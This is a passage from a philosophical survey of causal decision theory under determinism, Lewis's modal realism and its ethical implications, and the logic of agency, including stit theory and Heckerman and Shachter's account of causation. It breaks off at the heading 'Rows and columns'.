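Under causal theory, Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 for every value of p, so Suzie should take Bet 1. But if she does, the past and the laws must have determined that she would raise her hand, which makes P false and loses her $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this before she chooses, so following causal theory means taking a certain loss instead of a certain gain. This happens because the causal calculation includes a $10 prize that she could win only if the past or the laws were different. Under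 Jeffrey's theory, the bets are worth −$1 and $1, so she should take Bet 2.

Dorr's account of counterfactuals also gives the right answer here, because it implies that if Suzie had acted differently, the distant past would have been different too, and so would the truth value of P. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, also by Schwarz, points out that causal theorists who adopt Dorr's view can agree with Ahmed about the bet. But Kment rewrites P so that the problem returns. The new proposition is that the state *our* world was in at noon yesterday, together with the laws, whatever they are, necessitates that the agent won't raise a hand. In the worlds Dorr's account considers, the laws are the same and "our world" still refers to the actual one, so the new proposition has the same truth value whatever the agent does. With the same payoffs, the calculation again favours the losing bet.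 The problem therefore arises both for causal theorists who hold the past fixed and for those who hold the laws fixed.

### Excluding what would break the laws

Some causal theorists reply that Suzie has no decision to make. James Joyce argued in 2016 that if each state in the problem allows only one act, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. He does not think determinism rules out choice in general. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which both allow either act. Suzie cannot use such states because her payoffs depend on what the past has determined.

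Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that people in such cases still need advice. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Timothy Williamson who defends necessitism.) They describe a choice between two acts, with these payoffs:

| | P (determines the second act) | Q (determines the first act) | R (determines the first act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 0 | −100 | 200 |
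| Second act | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is almost certain of Q, and Ian is almost certain of R. It seems plain that Barbara should choose the second act, since she would probably lose 100 by choosing the first, and that Ian should choose the first. If neither faces a decision, decision theory cannot advise either of them. This is a good objection to the view that they face no decision, since both have to act without knowing what the past has determined.

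Sandgren and Williamson propose that agents should ignore outcomes they know they could reach only by breaking the laws. For each act, the agent discards the dependency hypotheses under which that act would involve a violation, scales up the probabilities of the others so that they sum to 1, and then applies Lewis's formula. For example, Simone can bet on a proposition H about the past, to which she gives a probability of 0.99. She wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false, but she knows that H and the laws together determine that she does not bet. On the usual causal calculation, the bet is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. Under the new rule, she discards H when she evaluates betting, which leaves only the $10 loss, so she declines. The same rule leads Suzie to Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent knows of no outcome that would break the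 laws, so she discards nothing and takes both boxes.

Ahmed had argued that a causal theory cannot make this move. He takes it to be essential to causal theory that agents ask what would happen if they acted otherwise, and so consider worlds they may be certain are not actual. Sandgren and Williamson answer that an agent can first use what is known about the actual world to exclude outcomes, then reason counterfactually about the rest. Their answer seems fair, since the agent excludes an outcome because it would break the laws, not because choosing the act would be bad news about the past.

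The rule needs a standard for how confident an agent must be before she excludes something. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether Suzie should still count the $10 prize if she is 99 per cent confident, rather than certain, that P determined Bet 2. Requiring certainty would send her back to Bet 1 at the slightest doubt, but a lower threshold would need a reason for where it is set.

A second difficulty comes from a case that Kment designed to test the proposal. A coin tossed yesterday had a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. The agent is certain of determinism, and P is again the proposition that the past and the laws determine that the agent does not raise a hand. Raising a hand is a bet that P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. Each bet pays $1.

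If the agent raises a hand, P is false, and the bet wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. Keeping the hand down makes P true, so that bet wins if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6. The agent should evidently keep the hand down. But winning and losing are both compatible with the laws whichever bet the agent takes, so on Kment's reading of the proposal there is no outcome to exclude. Raising the hand then has a utility of 0.6p + 0.4, compared with 0.6p for keeping it down, where p is the probability of P. The rule excludes outcomes that the agent could get only by breaking the laws, but it does not exclude unlawful ways of getting an outcome that the agent could also get lawfully.

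### Matching the facts that the decision leaves alone

Kment's own rule deals with this by comparing whole worlds. A fact is unaffected if the decision has no causal influence on it. The laws are unaffected, and so is the past unless causation can run backwards. Some later facts are also unaffected, such as the result of a random lottery draw. If someone declines to buy ticket 17 and it then wins, they would have won if they had bought it, because buying it would not have influenced the draw. The ship's present condition and everything its crew will do are unaffected by the archivist's decision.

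To evaluate an act, the agent considers only worlds that match ours in *all* the unaffected facts, and asks how good the outcome is at the matching worlds where the agent performs the act. If no such worlds exist, because the unaffected facts rule the act out, the agent cannot evaluate it directly. Kment therefore has the agent evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it:

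U(A) = the expected value of A's outcome at matching worlds, given that A is compatible with the unaffected facts.

If the unaffected facts allow Suzie to raise her hand, then under determinism they require it, so P is false and Bet 1 loses. By similar reasoning, Bet 2 wins. The rule also gives the right values, 0.4 and 0.6, in the coin case.

Under this rule, an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, as Lewis would advise, if she is certain that the unaffected facts do not settle her choice. If she is certain that they do, she should take one box, as Jeffrey would advise. If she is unsure, she averages the two evaluations, with weights that depend on how likely the facts are to settle her choice, given that the act is possible.

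This makes a small change of opinion matter a great deal. Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, and believes that the past gives one of the two choices a 99.99 per cent chance. The utilities are then 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two. If the agent becomes certain that the past settles the choice, the utilities jump to 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. Kment replies that the jump is to be expected, because assuming that an act is possible gives the agent no evidence about the boxes in the first case and nearly conclusive evidence in the second. That explains the jump, but it is still odd for a choice involving a million dollars to depend on the difference between a chance of 99.99 per cent and one of 100 per cent.

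The rule can also tell an agent to bet against a theory that the agent believes. Kment's example has three possibilities, and the agent wants to assert something true about a deterministic theory:

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| The theory is true, and the past determines that the agent denies it | 0.6 |
| The theory is true, and the past determines that the agent asserts it | 0.1 |
| The theory is false, and the past leaves both acts open | 0.3 |

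The agent is 70 per cent confident that the theory is true. To evaluate asserting it, the agent sets aside the first row, which leaves 0.1 for the theory being true and 0.3 for its being false, so the assertion has a 1/4 probability of being true. To evaluate denying it, the agent sets aside the second row, which leaves 0.6 for true and 0.3 for false, so the denial has a 1/3 probability of being true. The rule therefore favours denial. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. Many people will think that someone who cares only about speaking the truth should assert what they think is probably true, and they will count the case against the rule.

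If determinism is true, the laws combined with a complete description of yesterday entail the laws combined with a complete description of tomorrow, and vice versa. The two statements are therefore true at exactly the same worlds, and if a proposition is a set of worlds, they are the same proposition. But an agent can affect tomorrow, and nobody can affect yesterday or the laws. Kment concludes that being unaffected is a feature of something more fine-grained than sets of worlds. Causal reach therefore needs a finer notion of proposition than the existence predicate does.

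### Elga's proof and Fusco's answer

The objections so far have been to particular theories. Elga proves a more general result about any theory that values an act by its average value on the supposition that the agent performs it, including Jeffrey's, Lewis's, and Gibbard and Harper's.

Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks more likely true than false. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent now raises a hand. The agent faces two problems, each with the choice of raising the hand or keeping it down:

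- In "Betting on the laws", raising the hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. The agent cares only about being right, and so should apparently raise it.
- In "Newcomb on the past", the agent gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small bonus T for keeping the hand down. H is about 1900 and the agent cannot affect it, so on causal principles the hand should stay down.

Write P↑ for the agent's probabilities on the supposition of raising the hand, and P↓ for those on the supposition of keeping it down. Elga's argument can be put in five steps:

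1. Betting on the laws requires P↑(D) > P↓(not D), so that affirming D is more likely to be right than denying it.
2. Newcomb on the past requires P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H). If raising the hand made H even slightly more probable, a large enough M would outweigh T.
3. If the agent raises the hand and D is true, H must be true, so P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H).
4. If the agent keeps the hand down and H is true, D must be false, so P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D).
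5. By lines 2 to 4, P↑(D) ≤ P↓(not D), which contradicts line 1.

A causal theorist therefore has to give up either one of the two verdicts or this way of valuing acts. Kment gives up the second verdict and, as the example of the three possibilities shows, sometimes the first as well.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) hopes to keep both. Elga's proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities in the two problems, but Fusco replies that deliberation changes them. As people make up their minds, they become more confident about what they will do, and so about what a good predictor has forecast. Deterministic laws are like a very good predictor, so the probability of H can change in the same way.

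Fusco illustrates this with a choice between staying in Hoboken, New Jersey, and taking a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was staying, or $15 in Secaucus if it was going. Someone who is 75 per cent confident of staying values staying at 0.75 × 10 = $7.50 and going at 0.25 × 15 = $3.75. Staying looks better, and its expected value rises towards $10 as the person settles on it. In a second problem, which is a Newcomb problem, the predictor has paid $20 into the person's bank account if the forecast was staying, and $5 is in Secaucus either way, so going is better by $5. A person can begin both problems with the same probabilities and end up nearly certain of staying in the first and of going in the second. According to Fusco, Elga has shown that no single set of probabilities supports both choices at the moment of acting, but has not ruled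 out that an agent could start from one set and reach both choices.

If the person faces both problems at once, the prizes add up. At the initial probabilities, staying is then worth $22.50 and going $23.75. Neither choice is better under every possible forecast, so this is no longer a Newcomb problem, and a causal theorist may recommend either without inconsistency.

Fusco's distinction between initial and final probabilities is sound, but it gives Elga less than he asked for. Fusco requires an act to look at least as good as the alternatives even once the agent is almost certain of performing it. Suppose an agent who gives D a probability of 0.9 has become certain of keeping the hand down, and so of denying D. H can then be true only if D is false, so H has a probability of at most 0.1. If supposing a raised hand leaves the probability of H unchanged, as the second verdict requires, D also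 has a probability of at most 0.1 on that supposition, because a raised hand under D requires H. Affirming D thus seems to have at most a 10 per cent chance of being right, while denying it has a chance of exactly 10 per cent. Denying D therefore meets Fusco's condition, even though the agent finds D 90 per cent probable. Elga's premise was that the agent should affirm D, whereas Fusco's theory only permits it.

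### Keeping both, or choosing by context

Other replies change what it means to suppose a different act. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) develops a semantics on which, if you had chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. This fits the ordinary thought that a choice changes neither. But under determinism, no possible world combines a different act with the same laws and initial conditions, so the two claims cannot both describe a single possible world where you choose differently. Williamson and Sandgren accept this in one of their two solutions in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, which adds impossible worlds to the usual semantics. A causal theorist who follows them must say how to assign probabilities and values to worlds that could not have been actual.

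McNamara keeps to possible worlds and relies on the context-sensitivity illustrated by the example of Fred. Elga had briefly suggested something similar. The relevant counterfactuals hold the laws fixed and let the past vary when the agent is betting on the laws, and do the reverse when the prize depends on the past. Each of Elga's verdicts then follows from a different way of supposing the same act. The proof requires a single way of supposing for both problems, so it no longer applies.

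Elga notes that it is hard to say what to hold fixed when a choice combines features of both. Suppose raising one hand affirms D for a modest prize, while H still brings M and keeping the hand down still brings T. An agent who is 90 per cent confident of D and holds the laws fixed will think H at least 90 per cent likely supposing the hand is raised, and at most 10 per cent likely otherwise, so raising it is better if M is large enough. An agent who holds the past fixed will think H equally likely either way, so keeping the hand down is better by at least T. The contextualist needs a rule for choosing between these two suppositions, and it is not obvious that either the agent's beliefs or the prizes supply one.

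## If every possible world exists: Lewis and his critics

Causal decision theorists ask what happens at worlds where an agent acts differently, but they need not say what those worlds are. David Lewis held that they are universes as concrete as ours, whose inhabitants really do act differently. On his view, a thing can exist without being actual. He set out part of this view in 1970 and defended all of it in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986).

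### Universes like ours

Lewis called his view modal realism. As Bricker (2014) explains in *David Lewis*, on this view whatever might have happened in our world does happen in some world, so there are worlds where donkeys talk and pigs fly, and those donkeys are as concrete as ours. The merely possible c of the earlier two-world model is, for Lewis, an ordinary thing in another universe. His possible men are flesh and blood, unlike Linsky and Zalta's merely possible man in the doorway, which is not a man at all.

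Lewis believed in these worlds "because the hypothesis is serviceable". It lets philosophers explain possibility, and much else, using notions they already have. The explanation would be circular if "world" meant a way things could be, so Lewis defined worlds by distance. Two things are worldmates if every part of one lies at some distance, in space or time, from every part of the other. A world is a whole whose parts are all related in this way to each other and to nothing else. Lewis assumed that if one thing is related in this way to a second, and the second to a third, the first is related to the third. It follows that nobody lives in two worlds.

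On Lewis's view, the archivist who restores the recordings and the one who funds the school are two different people. "The archivist could have funded the school" is true because a counterpart, someone in another world who closely resembles the archivist, does fund it.

Lewis still needed the existence predicate. In a postscript in *Philosophical Papers* (1983), he distinguished being part of a world from existing "from the standpoint of" it. When we ask whether something is F at a world, we normally ignore the inhabitants of other worlds, but we don't ignore numbers, which are not part of any world. D(w) therefore contains the parts of w together with numbers and some other sets. E!x is false at w of anyone who lives in another world, although that person exists in the widest sense. Lewis took this widest sense seriously. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David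 Lewis's Metaphysics*, he imagines someone who says flatly that there is no god, while Lewis himself says that there are countless gods, none of them our worldmates. He says that at least one of the two speakers is making a mistake of fact.

### "Actual" as a word like "here"

If all these worlds exist, ours is special only in that we live in it, as Lewis argued in *Anselm and Actuality* (1970). The word "actual" refers to the world where someone says it, just as "present" refers to the time when someone says it. People in other worlds are therefore right to call their own worlds actual. But "all worlds are actual" is false whoever says it, just as nobody can truly say that all times are present.

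Lewis's main evidence that "actual" means "part of this world" is that we know we are actual. Philosophers in other worlds are just as sure that they are actual, and anything we could point to in our world is also found in some other world. If actuality were a special property that only one world had, it would be a mystery how we knew that ours was the one. On Lewis's reading there is no mystery, because "I am actual" is true whenever anyone says it, like "I am here".

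Lewis used this analysis against the ontological argument. He was willing to grant that some being, at some world, has a greatness that nothing at any world exceeds. But the argument needs a being whose greatness in *our* world is unexceeded. Our world's being actual is no reason to expect such a being here, because the inhabitants of even the most mediocre world could say that theirs alone is actual.

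On Lewis's account, the crew of the departed ship are actual. They are twelve billion light years away, and anything at some distance from us, however great, is part of our world. A thing can therefore be actual even if it is out of causal reach. There is no distance, great or small, between us and a crew in another world. Lewis holds that such a crew exists, but they are not actual for us, and neither they nor we can affect the other.

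The archivist's calculation is unchanged, as long as the archivist cares about the language surviving in their own world. Worlds where the ship survived and worlds where it broke up both exist, and p is the archivist's probability of living in one where it survived.

### Why nothing in one world causes anything in another

Lewis thought that the impossibility of causation between worlds followed from what causation is, so he did not need a separate rule against it. In *Causation* (1973), he quotes David Hume's remark that without the cause the effect "never had existed". On Lewis's analysis, an event E depends causally on an event C in the same world W if E is absent from the worlds most like W among those where C does not occur.

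To apply this across worlds, we have to compare pairs of worlds. Suppose C is a launch at world V and E is a birth at world W. *Trans-World Causation Revisited* (Barceló Aspeitia 2014) sets out the natural extension: E depends on C if, of all the pairs whose first world lacks C, those most like ⟨V, W⟩ have a second world that lacks E. Lewis argued that this condition always fails. Removing C means replacing V with a slightly different world, but we don't have to replace W, and no world is more like W than W itself. The closest pairs therefore still have W as their second world, and E occurs there.

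Eduardo García-Ramírez objected in 2012 that two pairs can also be alike in how their members are related. If V and W closely resemble each other, changing V alone makes them less alike, so a pair in which both have changed might be closer to the original. Barceló Aspeitia replies with a dilemma. If a closer pair must also have closer members, Lewis's argument applies as before, since no substitute is closer to W than W itself. If only the relation between the members counts, E will almost never depend on C, even in cases of ordinary causation. This is because any world X resembles itself exactly as W resembles itself, so ⟨X, X⟩ perfectly matches ⟨W, W⟩ however strange X is, and some strange world will contain E without C. Barceló Aspeitia concludes that no mixture of the two standards is natural enough to count as Lewis's own.

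Torza (2014), in *What Trans-World Causation Could and Could Not Be*, also rejects García-Ramírez's argument, because the argument treats similarity between worlds as measurable by degree. But he offers a new proof that causation between worlds is possible. It combines the counterfactual analysis with three other claims that Lewis accepted: that there is a world for every way things could be, that any things whatever make up a whole, and that the laws of nature belong to the best overall theory of what happens. The third claim allows causation between worlds because the best theory of two worlds taken together might link events in one to events in the other. If the proof works, Lewis had to give up one of these claims or admit that some worlds are not causally isolated. The borders between worlds would stay the same, however, because Lewis defined them by distance and only then inferred that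 causes cannot cross them.

### If every good and evil happens somewhere

In 1974 Robert Adams asked what could be wrong with bringing about an evil if it will occur "in some other possible world anyway". Suppose the archivist assigns a value of 8 to the language being alive in at least one possible world, and 2 to someone funding the school in at least one. Both happen in some world, so each act is worth 10, and no evidence about the ship could change that.

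Mark Heller developed the objection in 2003 with a pair of cases, which Cresswell (2005) quotes in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*. In the first, a child called Righty is drowning and only Roz can save her, so Roz plainly must. In the second, another child, Lefty, is also drowning, on a distant planet where only Lisa can save her. An electron in Roz's brain and one in Lisa's must always have opposite spins, and each woman's choice begins with her electron. If Roz chooses to save Righty, Lisa will let Lefty drown, and if Roz does not, Lisa will save Lefty. One child will drown whatever Roz does, and Heller doubts that she has any clear obligation to save Righty. He thinks modal realism puts all of us in Roz's position in the second case, and that any theory that excuses her in the first case must be wrong.

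Pruss (2021) makes the same complaint about theories on which every outcome of a quantum process happens in some branch of reality. On these theories, he argues, preventing an evil would only change which branch one inhabits. He thinks this destroys the part of ethics that concerns consequences and leaves, at most, duties about one's own conduct.

Lewis replied that the objection misdescribes what people want. Someone who wants to win a lottery wants to be the winner, and takes no comfort from knowing that somebody will win. In the same way, a decent person wants to be someone who does no evil, and cares about the people around them. Lewis wrote that evils in other worlds "aren't your evils". Wanting the whole system of worlds to be better is also futile, because the system could not have been different. Lewis thought that only an especially pure utilitarian, who counts all good alike wherever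 it occurs, would still have a problem, and he had little sympathy for that position. In *Reply to McMichael*, he called it a "strange doctrine" that only the total balance of good and evil matters. He did think that rational agents maximise expected value, as *What Would Lewis Do?* notes, but an agent can value an outcome partly for who does what in it.

This explains why most people would go on saving children if they became modal realists, but it will not satisfy an impartial agent, who thinks a drowning child counts equally wherever she is. On Lewis's view, the children in other worlds are as real as Righty. If being far away doesn't make a child matter less, it is hard to see why having no spatial relation to us should. Cresswell compares Lewis's reply, if it is meant as a reply about morality, to the claim that rich countries are responsible only for their own poor. Lewis can point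 out that concern for the whole plurality never favours one act over another, so even a slight extra concern for one's worldmates is enough to favour saving the child, but an agent without that extra concern has no reason to save her.

### Two attempts to answer the impartial agent

Cresswell thinks the objection goes wrong earlier, because obligation depends on a ranking of worlds and not on a sum over them. On the account he borrows from Fred Feldman, an agent should do something if some world open to them where they do it is better than every such world where they don't. The ranking can count everyone in each world equally. Roz should save Righty because some world open to her where she does is better than every one where she doesn't, whether or not those worlds exist as Lewis believed. For a modal realist, "if I don't save her, my counterpart will" means only "if I don't save her, I could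 have", which makes Roz's failure worse.

Cresswell also objects that Heller's second case is not a model of modal realism, because Lefty is an actual child on an actual planet. He is right about the meaning of "possible", but Lewis also claimed that the children in other worlds exist. An agent who cares equally about everyone who exists will want to know why a good analysis of "possible" should exclude them from the sum. Cresswell concedes that Lewis may be unable to distinguish other worlds from disconnected parts of actuality, but he thinks modal realism is doomed anyway if Lewis can't.

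*Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (2022) uses Lewis's own decision theory, which favours taking both boxes. The paper pairs the agent with a counterpart who always does the opposite.

| | The counterpart saves a child | The counterpart lets a child die |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a child | Two saved | One saved, one dead |
| The agent lets a child die | One saved, one dead | Two dead |

Saving the child leaves one more child alive, whatever the counterpart does. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent's act is evidence about what the counterpart does but doesn't cause it. On this argument, anyone who takes both boxes should save the child, even if they are impartial across worlds.

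If the counterpart always does the opposite, "two saved" and "two dead" never happen. They resemble the $10 prize that Suzie could win only if the past or the laws were different. The paper replies that nothing forces the counterpart's choice, because Lewis denied that there are necessary connections between distinct things. But as Bricker explains it, that denial is a principle about what worlds there are: if two things coexist in one world, another world contains a duplicate of one and no duplicate of the other. It doesn't imply that the whole collection of worlds could have been different, and Lewis held that it could not. The paper therefore needs impossible worlds to explain how an agent could save a child while the rest of the plurality stays as it was. Some causal theorists also use impossible worlds to deal with determinism, but those who think Suzie should ignore the prize she can't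 reach should also ignore "two saved" and "two dead", and then both acts lead to one child saved and one dead.

### Many worlds, with actuality absolute

Adams thought that our disapproval of bringing about evils reflects a belief that the actual is special absolutely, not just in relation to us. Phillip Bricker's view, which he calls Leibnizian realism in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds* (2006), allows for this without giving up Lewis's worlds. He holds that all possible worlds exist and are concrete, but that actuality is an indefinable property that a world has or lacks absolutely, and that it marks a difference in fundamental kind.

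Bricker believes in the worlds for a different reason than Lewis. He calls it wishful thinking to infer that a theory is true from the benefits of believing it. His own argument is that thinking about something is a relation, and a relation requires both of the things it relates. If someone thinks about a solid gold dodecahedron and no actual one exists, there must be merely possible ones to think about. Few people who don't already believe in merely possible things will grant that thinking is a relation of this kind, since one can apparently think about a round square too, and Bricker denies that there are any.

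Lewis had two arguments against absolute actuality. The first was that it is contingent which world is actual, and what is contingent varies from world to world, so actuality must be relative to worlds. Bricker answers by separating what is true *at* a world, meaning what the world represents as being so, from what is true *of* it. Every world represents itself as actual. If only one world can be actual at a time, "w is actual" is true at v exactly when v is w. A merely possible world is therefore actual *at* itself, although this is false *of* it. That is enough to make it contingent which world is actual. Lewis needed the same distinction himself, because he held that Hubert Humphrey wins the 1968 presidential election at some world without literally being part of it. The man who wins there is Humphrey's counterpart.

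The second argument concerned how we know that we are actual if a merely possible person can have all the same evidence. Bricker replies that the *concept* of actuality can work like "here" even if the *property* is absolute. Speakers use the concept to pick out a property through their own case, but that property may be one that some things have and others simply lack. He adds that believers in sets face a similar puzzle about how they know that they are not sets. On one version of his view, knowing that one is actual means knowing something substantial about one's place among the worlds. An actual person then has this knowledge, while an exact duplicate in a merely possible world, with the same evidence and confidence, does not. Bricker accepts this result and calls it "epistemic chauvinism". It is a serious drawback, since the duplicate would defend the view in the same words.

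If only one world is absolutely actual, the total of *actual* good depends on what people do, so an agent can care equally about everyone actual and still have a reason to save the child. But Bricker allows that merely possible people have the same sorts of physical and mental qualities as we do, so their pain must feel the same as ours. He also doubts that calling actual things "more real" adds anything. The agent would therefore have to believe that whose pain counts depends on an indefinable property that has no effect on how pain feels.

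### Island universes

Lewis and Bricker also disagree about how far actuality extends. An island universe is a part of actuality that has no spatial, temporal or causal connection to our part. Lewis had to say that island universes are impossible. By his definition, two disconnected spacetimes are two worlds, so no single world contains both, and what is true at no world is impossible.

This is an awkward result, and Bricker thinks other principles Lewis accepted seem to imply the opposite. Imagine a universe made of two vast regions joined only by a narrow bridge of space. If anything can exist without the things separate from it, the two regions could apparently exist without the bridge. With no path between them, there would seem to be no distance between them either. Now suppose that nothing ever crosses the bridge. The people on the far side are still our worldmates, and Lewis's decent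 person has reason to care about them. But if the bridge were missing, they would inhabit another world, and what happens to them would be "neither here nor there". An unused strip of empty space seems too minor to make that difference.

A variant of the archivist's choice tests this. Suppose there was never a ship, but a physical theory implies that people in a disconnected spacetime happen to speak the lost language. The archivist gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and values the language only if it is actually alive or preserved. On Bricker's view the speakers may be actual, so funding the school is worth 9.2 and restoring the recordings 8. On Lewis's view, speakers in a disconnected spacetime cannot be actual for the archivist, so funding the school is worth only 2 and the archivist should restore the recordings. Lewis also has to say that the theory is impossible as a theory about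 actuality, however well it explains what physicists observe. That seems a good reason not to treat isolation as the limit of what is actual.

A follower of Lewis could avoid this by dropping the definition and treating "x and y are actual together" as a basic relation that can hold between disconnected spacetimes. But what is possible would then depend partly on which things stood in this unexplained relation, and a main attraction of Lewis's theory was that it explained possibility without assuming any such notion.

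Bricker still separates worlds by isolation but allows several to be actual at once. He therefore evaluates propositions at classes of worlds, where each class specifies which worlds are actual. If there were only two worlds, a and b, there would be four classes: {a}, {b}, {a, b} and the empty class. "World a is actual" is true at {a} and {a, b}, because a belongs to both. A proposition is possible if true at some class and necessary if true at every class. "Exactly two worlds are actual" is true at {a, b}, so island universes are possible.

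Bricker also accepts the extreme cases, that there might have been no actual world and that every world might have been actual. He thinks we can rule out the first, since we know that ours is actual, but he does not rule out the second. If every world is actual, and would have been actual whatever anyone did, the total of actual good is fixed, and the impartial agent again has no reason to prefer one act to another.

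## Sets of worlds an agent can ensure or prevent, 1988 to 2021

Cresswell's answer to Heller relies on the idea of a world that is open to an agent, but a Kripke model doesn't show which worlds are open. For example, the earlier two-world model was the same whether b or a storm settled the ship's departure. Since the 1980s, logicians, decision theorists and researchers on agency have added this information in different ways.

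Suppose Ann and Ben are in separate rooms, and each sets a switch at the same moment. A lamp lights only if both switches are on. There are four worlds:

| | Ben's switch on | Ben's switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's switch on | v1: lit | v2: dark |
| Ann's switch off | v3: dark | v4: dark |

Ann can ensure that the lamp stays dark, but not that it lights. She still has some influence over whether it lights, but none over Ben's switch.

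### Choices that divide the possible futures

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the logic of "sees to it that" to Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100. He credits Brian Chellas with the first explicit semantics, in 1969. Chellas held that an agent sees to it that Q if Q is true at all the worlds "under the control of" that agent, but he did not explain what this control is. In 1988, Belnap and Michael Perloff began publishing a more definite theory, known as stit theory after the initials of "sees to it that".

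The theory starts from a tree of moments that branches only towards the future, because the past is settled. A history is one complete path through the tree and corresponds to a possible world. At each moment, every agent has a choice set, which divides the histories passing through that moment into non-overlapping cells, one for each option. By choosing an option, the agent narrows the histories to one cell but cannot select a particular history within it.

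Four histories pass through the moment when Ann and Ben set their switches. Ann's cells are the rows of the table, {v1, v2} and {v3, v4}, and Ben's are the columns, {v1, v3} and {v2, v4}.

John Horty and Belnap defined the most widely used version in *The deliberative stit* (1995). An agent sees to it that Q, at a moment on a history h, if two conditions hold:

1. Q is true on every history in the agent's cell that contains h.
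2. Q is false on at least one history through that moment.

Under the second condition, an agent cannot see to something that was already settled. In Belnap's example, someone who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged does not thereby see to it that anyone is injured, even though bandaging an injured man requires that there be one. Likewise, Ann can see to it that there is a dark lamp in the house, but not that there is a lamp.

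On v3, where only Ben's switch is on, Ann sees to it that the lamp is dark. Ben does not, because his cell also contains v1, where the lamp is lit. On v4 each of them sees to it that the lamp is dark, although it would still have been dark if either one alone had chosen differently, so an agent can see to a result without making a difference to it. On v1 the lamp is lit, and Ann and Ben see to that only as a pair. The pair's cell, {v1}, is the overlap of Ann's cell and Ben's.

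The theory also accounts for refraining. When Ann turns her switch on, she sees to it that she does *not* see to it that the lamp is dark. Both conditions hold, because "she does not see to it that the lamp is dark" is true throughout her cell {v1, v2} and false on v3. Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, draws the lesson for debates about free will that an agent with alternatives may not have been able to bring about the opposite, though people often assume otherwise. Ann has an alternative to keeping the lamp dark, but none of her options guarantees that it lights.

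Belnap and Perloff's original version works backwards from a result. If the lamp is dark an hour later, Ann has seen to it provided that some earlier choice of hers guaranteed that it would be dark then. This version requires comparing different histories at the same clock time, but it leads to the same conclusions about the lamp.

Both versions assume that agents choose independently. Any option of Ann's must be compatible with any option of Ben's, so that at least one history lies in both cells. Müller explains that the natural reason for this is that people who act at the same time in different places cannot affect each other. But the tree does not represent places, so stit theorists have to add independence as a separate axiom.

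Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, borrows a dominance ordering from decision theory because what an agent can guarantee doesn't settle what the agent should do. If a lamp lights only when Ann's and Ben's switches are both on, and a lit lamp is better than a dark one, then turning on Ann's switch gives a better result when Ben's is on and the same result when it is off. Ann should turn hers on, even though she cannot see to it that the lamp lights.

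### Variables that stay the same whatever one does

In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter defined causation using only existing concepts from decision theory. Causal graphs usually rely on interventions, which are actions that set one variable and affect others only through it. Heckerman and Shachter object that we can't recognise an intervention unless we already know some causes. For example, giving someone a large sum of stolen money makes them wealthier, but it counts as an intervention on wealth only if knowing about the theft doesn't separately affect their happiness.

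They start instead from Savage's acts, states and outcomes. Write x[S, D] for the value that a variable x takes in state S if the agent does D. Then x is unresponsive to the decision if, for every possible state S and any two acts D1 and D2,

x[S, D1] = x[S, D2].

Let the state be the setting of Ben's switch. His switch is unresponsive to Ann's decision because, in each state, it stays where it is whatever she does. The lamp is responsive because it varies with her decision in at least one state. When Ben's switch is on, the lamp is lit if Ann turns hers on and dark if she doesn't. For the archivist, the recordings are responsive and the crew's existence is not, which agrees with what the causal graph showed about reach.

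If Ben could see Ann's switch before setting his own, a state would have to include what he would do for each setting of hers. There would then be four states: Ben always chooses on, always chooses off, copies Ann, or does the opposite. Such states are in effect Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Nobody can observe which one holds, because Ann performs only one of her two acts. Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can answer the what-if questions involved, and report that decision-makers are comfortable doing so.

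To define causes, they need a second notion. Suppose Ann's switch sometimes jams. Let d be her decision, s the position of her switch and l the state of the lamp. The lamp is unresponsive to d *in states limited by s* if, for every possible state S and any two acts,

s[S, D1] = s[S, D2] implies l[S, D1] = l[S, D2].

Whenever her decision would not move the switch, it would not change the lamp. This is true if her decision affects the lamp only through the switch, but not if she might pull out the lamp's plug by reaching for a jammed switch.

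A set of variables C causes x, with respect to certain decisions, if x is unresponsive to those decisions in states limited by C and no smaller part of C meets this condition. For example, the position of Ann's switch is a cause of the lamp's state with respect to her decision. The empty set does not meet the condition, because the lamp's state is responsive to her decision.

Heckerman and Shachter prove that any variable in a set of causes must be responsive unless it is itself a decision. Ben's switch is unresponsive to Ann's decision, so it is not a cause of the light with respect to that decision, even though the lamp can't light without it. If we also include Ben's decision, the two switches together are a cause.

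They accept this and ask anyone who calls something a cause to specify a decision that could change it. For example, a patient's genes are not a cause of recovery with respect to a doctor's recommendation, which can't alter them, but they may be a cause with respect to an imagined gene therapy. Nobody has to be able to carry out the imagined decision, so the crew's existence can be a cause with respect to the decision to launch, even though the archivist cannot change it.

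Heckerman and Shachter also prove that an unresponsive variable is probabilistically independent of the decision. They reason that we can learn about such a variable from the state but not from the act. This independence fails in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the opaque box are unresponsive to the agent's choice, but the choice is strong evidence about them. The theorem assumes that an act is no evidence about the state. The definition of unresponsiveness doesn't need that assumption, so a causal decision theorist can accept the definition and reject the theorem.

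### Rows and columns

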